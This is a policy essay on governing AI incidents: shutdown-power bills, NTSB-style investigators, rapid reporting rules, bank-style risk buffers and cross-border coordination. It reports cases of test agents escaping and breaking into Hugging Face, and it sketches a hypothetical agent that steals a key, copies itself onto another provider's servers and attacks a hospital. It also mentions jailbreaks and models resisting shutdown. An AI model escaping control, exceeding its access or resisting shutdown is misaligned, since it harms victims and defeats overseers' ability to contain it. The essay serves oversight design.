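Export controls are also a poor tool for containment. The June order applied only to foreign nationals, so a provider that could check its users' nationality would have kept serving Americans, including any who meant to misuse the model.

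A dedicated law could set out who decides, on what evidence, and how a provider can appeal. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced such a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, and a company that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026).

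The bill would probably have missed both of that summer's main cases. It covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems offered to others. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test and used an unreleased model. The bill also requires a system to have earned at least $500 million in the previous year, which, if read literally, excludes any model in its first days on the market, like Fable 5 in June. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, so DHS might not learn of one in time to use its power to stop it. Congress could fix these gaps by covering internal testing, dropping the revenue threshold for emergencies and requiring an immediate first notice.

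### Investigating without prosecuting

In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates why a plane crashed and the Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules. Pilots and manufacturers can be more open with the NTSB because it has no power to fine them. AI companies largely investigate their own incidents, which critics quoted in SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* see as a conflict of interest.

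Two bills would create something closer to the NTSB. Senator Edward Markey's bill, from September 2026, proposes a five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The board could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, it would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses, which none of the reporting laws now in force provides.

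A House bill from November, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would put a similar board inside CISA. Its members would vote on which incidents to review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. Their findings would not assign civil or criminal liability, which should encourage witnesses to talk. But housing the board in CISA is a mistake, because the board would often have to judge how well CISA responded to an incident, and after the leak of CISA's own cloud keys, the agency would have been reviewing itself.

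Both boards would focus on cybersecurity, so neither would be likely to investigate a chatbot that had told thousands of people the wrong dose of a medicine.

### Which body should do what

A country could give these jobs to a neutral coordination centre, an industry body, a government agency or an independent investigator. The ratings in the table are rough judgements based on how similar bodies have worked.

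| | Coordination centre, like CERT/CC | Industry body, like the Frontier Model Forum | Government agency, like CISA | Investigator, like the NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | High, because it can't punish anyone | High among members, lower outside | Mixed, because reports may become evidence | Fairly high, if its findings can't establish liability |
| Access to models and logs | Whatever companies offer | Good, but only from members | Limited, unless a law compels disclosure | Good, with subpoenas |
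| Speed | Hours, if staffed at night | Hours between members | Hours to days | Months |
| Legal power | None | None | Can order containment, if a law allows it | Can compel evidence but not repairs |
| Main conflict of interest | Relies on government money | Relies on its members' money | Political pressure, and its own mistakes | Few, if its budget and members are secure |

People are less likely to report candidly to a body that can punish them, so no single body should do every job. A coordination centre is best placed to serve as the contact point and do the first analysis. A government agency must hold the power to order a shutdown, because a private body can't. A separate investigator should find out afterwards what went wrong. The Frontier Model Forum can keep its current role, with a direct line to the coordination centre.

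One objection to having four bodies is that they will be slower than one and will quarrel. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote its report, argued that CISA already looks after eight sectors and is used to problems that cross them. Johnson (2026) reported in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicted a bureaucratic turf war over any such role.

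A turf war over AI incidents may already have begun. In *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026), experts warned that without CISA the task force could stumble in its work with infrastructure operators. *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that later in November the task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Operators have been reporting cyberattacks to CISA for years. A clear lead agency would help, mainly by giving callers one number to ring, and other agencies could still handle some of the cases.

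### Notice within 24 hours

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, built a proposal around early warning, copying parts of it from the rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens. It has three phases:

1. Preparation. Before releasing a leading model, its provider writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk. The argument breaks down into specific claims with evidence for each. One might be that the model can't help a programmer with no security training to find and exploit flaws in realistic software.
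2. Rapid response. Any event that weakens one of these claims is an incident. The provider must tell a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering it. The agency coordinates emergency containment if necessary.
3. Hardening. The agency can examine the model and the provider's records to find the cause. It can then require every relevant provider to improve its safeguards.

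Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025), a summary of the proposal, gives the example of a provider that catches someone using its model to help make a bioweapon. The agency then brings together experts on AI security, biological weapons and pandemics. It later finds out how the person got past the safeguards and may make other providers update their classifiers. That power would be especially useful against jailbreaks that work on several companies' models.

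The proposal's best idea is to define an incident as an event that weakens a claim in a provider's safety case, because this covers near misses without anyone having to list them beforehand. But providers write their own safety cases, and a vague claim is hard to weaken. A cautious lawyer would replace "this model cannot help with X" with "the company takes reasonable steps to prevent X". The agency would therefore have to review safety cases before models are released, which would bring the system close to licensing.

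The proposal also covers only models that the public can use, although Ortega notes that providers could write cases for internal use too. With that extension, a notice sent within 24 hours of OpenAI's alert on 27 June would have reached the government 13 days before agents first copied Hugging Face's data. But OpenAI's staff would have needed to recognise the alert as an incident to send the notice, and they didn't recognise it as one.

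Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, a milder version before Congress, would give developers seven days to report incidents to the Commerce Department. It would cover cases where models try to evade oversight or resist shutdown, even if nobody is hurt, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. A report filed at the seven-day deadline could still have arrived before the July break-in, but it would usually be too late for an incident that unfolds over a weekend.

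### Better connections

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the think tank CNAS, proposed strengthening existing institutions before creating new powers. CAISI would lead the government's work on AI risks and receive enough money to do it. AI companies would help rewrite CISA's response playbooks and join the AI-ISAC. Officials, companies and nonprofits would hold regular drills, and a review after each serious incident would collect the lessons. The government would also prepare a plan to make sharing compulsory if voluntary sharing proved inadequate.

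Egan and colleagues argue that preparation protects the AI industry as well as the public, because a disaster could set AI back the way Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear energy. That was a sensible argument to make to an administration that disliked regulation. Most of the recommendations are cheap, but the events of 2026 suggest they aren't enough. Better connections would have helped OpenAI and Hugging Face find each other sooner, but they don't settle what happens when a provider refuses to stop.

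### Borrowing from bank regulation

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators began to watch for risks building up across all banks, as well as checking whether each one was safe. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes the same approach for the models that AI companies use internally. It takes much of its design from Basel III, international rules that require banks with riskier assets to hold more capital.

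The proposal's first layer handles reports. Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators send their findings to a coordinator, which sorts them and passes each to one of four working groups: hacking, biology and chemistry, loss of control, or theft and sabotage of models. Each group has prepared playbooks, and its members are independent of the company that sent the report. Because the coordinator receives everyone's reports, it could notice that the same jailbreak works on two companies' models in the same month, which neither company could see alone.

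The second layer decides how much protection each model needs before anything goes wrong. The main measure, effective compute-at-risk, estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

$$\text{ECAR} = C \cdot A \cdot R.$$

Here $C$ is the computing power used to train the model, $A$ is its autonomy and $R$ is its reach, meaning the share of other systems and users it could affect. $A$ and $R$ run from 0 to 1. A model with a higher score gets tighter network isolation, more audits and a slower release. Two other measures record how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure and how thoroughly people have tested it. Testing counts for more when testers have better access. With the paper's provisional weights, 500 hours by fully independent testers count as 500 if the testers can examine the model's parameters, but as 100 if they can only send it requests.

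The agents that broke into Hugging Face show the difficulty with $R$. A model sealed inside a test environment has almost no reach, so the proposal sets a small minimum $R$ for very capable models. If that minimum is 0.02 and $R$ rises to 0.5 when the agents reach the internet, the score becomes 25 times as high. The coordinator is meant to recalculate whenever a model's reach changes, but it can only do so if somebody has noticed the escape. The buffers would therefore work better for risks that a company knows it is taking than for those it has missed.

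*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* acknowledges where the comparison with banking fails. Nobody can audit a model's capabilities the way they audit a balance sheet. A central bank can rescue a failing bank with emergency money, but there is no equivalent once a dangerous AI system has spread. Officials might also use the reporting system for surveillance or to punish companies they dislike, so the paper proposes limiting how they may use the data and ending the system unless lawmakers renew it. The first layer looks worth trying soon, since it needs little more than a coordinator and willing companies. The scores need years of testing before anyone should rely on them.

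### What NIST plans to do

NIST's own plans, described in its report on the May workshop (NIST IR 8621), are more modest and more likely to happen. NIST expects to update SP 800-61, the standard guide to incident response, with a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI. According to MeriTalk, it is also considering a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Part B would fill a larger gap than Part A.

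NIST will also set up a community of organisations to exchange lessons and hold exercises, and a smaller group of companies that build and test highly capable agents. Members of the smaller group commented on the practices for controlling agents that came out in October. Other work will cover which records of an AI system's behaviour investigators need. The plan has no deadlines, and NIST can't make anyone follow its advice. But its guides have shaped how American security teams work for decades, so a good Part B could give hospitals and banks a routine they now lack.

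### Working across borders

FIRST, the forum of incident response teams, has members in countries whose governments are bitter rivals. It admits teams rather than states, and the teams mostly have the same goal when a worm appears. Politics can still interfere, as in 2019, when FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei because of American export restrictions.

Rival states have more reason to withhold information about AI incidents than about internet security incidents. A warning about a worm explains how to block it, but a report that a model has learned to break into networks reveals how advanced the model is, and a description of a jailbreak shows readers how to carry it out. FIRST's approach therefore suits only some kinds of information sharing. Competing states could exchange emergency contacts, agree on a few severity levels and warn each other of an incident in progress without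 revealing how the AI model involved works. Egan and colleagues also recommended talking to adversaries about how to respond to AI incidents in real time.

Nine countries and the European Union launched a network of AI safety institutes in 2024. China does not belong to it. The members have tested models together and compared their methods, and in 2025 they gave the network a new name that emphasises measurement and evaluation. They could analyse a strange model quickly and probably know each other well enough to ask for help. But the network has no power over companies, and it mainly tests models before something goes wrong.

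On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it suits an agreement between rivals better than the institutes' network does. Firm commitments will be hard to get. ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026) reported that President Trump has rejected new federal rules and called his accord with the AI companies "morally binding". A list of emergency contacts in each country would be easier to agree on than general principles about control, and more useful during an incident.

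Australia plans to legislate without waiting for an agreement. After OpenAI's late notice about the Medicare portal, the government said it wanted AI companies to report incidents with rogue agents to both the affected organisation and the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency. It hoped to introduce the law before the end of 2026. Telling the affected organisation directly is the most useful part, because that organisation has to search its own systems. But Australia may find it hard to enforce the duty against a company with no staff or assets there.

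### A weekend exercise

Suppose an American company, Provider A, is testing an agent. The agent escapes and steals an access key from a German engineering firm. It uses the key to start copies of itself on the servers of another American company, Provider B. The copies break into a hospital group in Brisbane. Hospital staff notice odd logins at 2 p.m. on a Saturday in July, when it is midnight in New York. The table gives one plausible course of events over the next 72 hours.

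| Hour | Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Should the hospital disconnect its staff scheduling system? | The hospital |
| 2 | Who in government should know? | The hospital, which calls the Australian Signals Directorate |
| 4 | Whose account is behind the attack? | Provider B, if its night staff answer |
| 7 | Should Provider B block the German firm's key? | Provider B |
| 10 | Are the stolen key and the break-in one incident, and whose agent is it? | No body has this job |
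| 16 | Should the test stop? | Provider A, once someone has told it |
| 17 | What if Provider A refuses? | No body with a clear legal power |
| 24 | Which other organisations need a warning? | National cyber agencies, using contacts they made through FIRST |
| 36 | Must Provider A give the hospital its logs? | No body can compel this quickly across borders |
| 48 | Is it safe to restart the test? | Provider A alone, since no outside body has to approve |
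| 72 | Who finds out why it happened? | No independent body with authority in all three countries |

The hospital and Provider B do well on their own. The worst delay comes between hours 7 and 16, when the German firm's key no longer works but the agent may have others. During those nine hours, three organisations each have part of the answer, but nobody combines the parts. A coordination centre could do so without any legal power.

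It would need good telephone numbers. The news has to pass from the hospital to the Australian agency, then to Provider B, the German firm and Provider A, which makes four calls. If each has an 80% chance of reaching someone on a weekend night, all four succeed with probability

$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41.$$

With a second, equally reliable contact at each organisation, the chance of reaching someone rises to 96% per call and about 85% for the whole chain. This assumes that the contacts' availability is independent, which may not hold if, for example, they are all at the same conference. Still, keeping an up-to-date list with two names for each organisation takes very little work. Ringing everyone on the list as a drill could test it in an evening.

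New laws would fill only some of the gaps. If a 24-hour reporting deadline also covered internal tests, Provider A would have to report by hour 40, long after the test had stopped. The report would help warn victims but not contain the agent. The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't apply, because the agent escaped from a test. Australia's planned law would require Provider A to tell the hospital, but perhaps not to hand over its logs.

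The investigation would be the hardest part to arrange. Markey's proposed board would look mainly at American federal systems and critical infrastructure, so a hospital in Brisbane would be outside its main focus. Australian investigators could examine the hospital's records, German ones could ask how the key was stolen, and American ones might be able to compel Provider A to hand over its logs, but nobody would have the authority to bring all three together.
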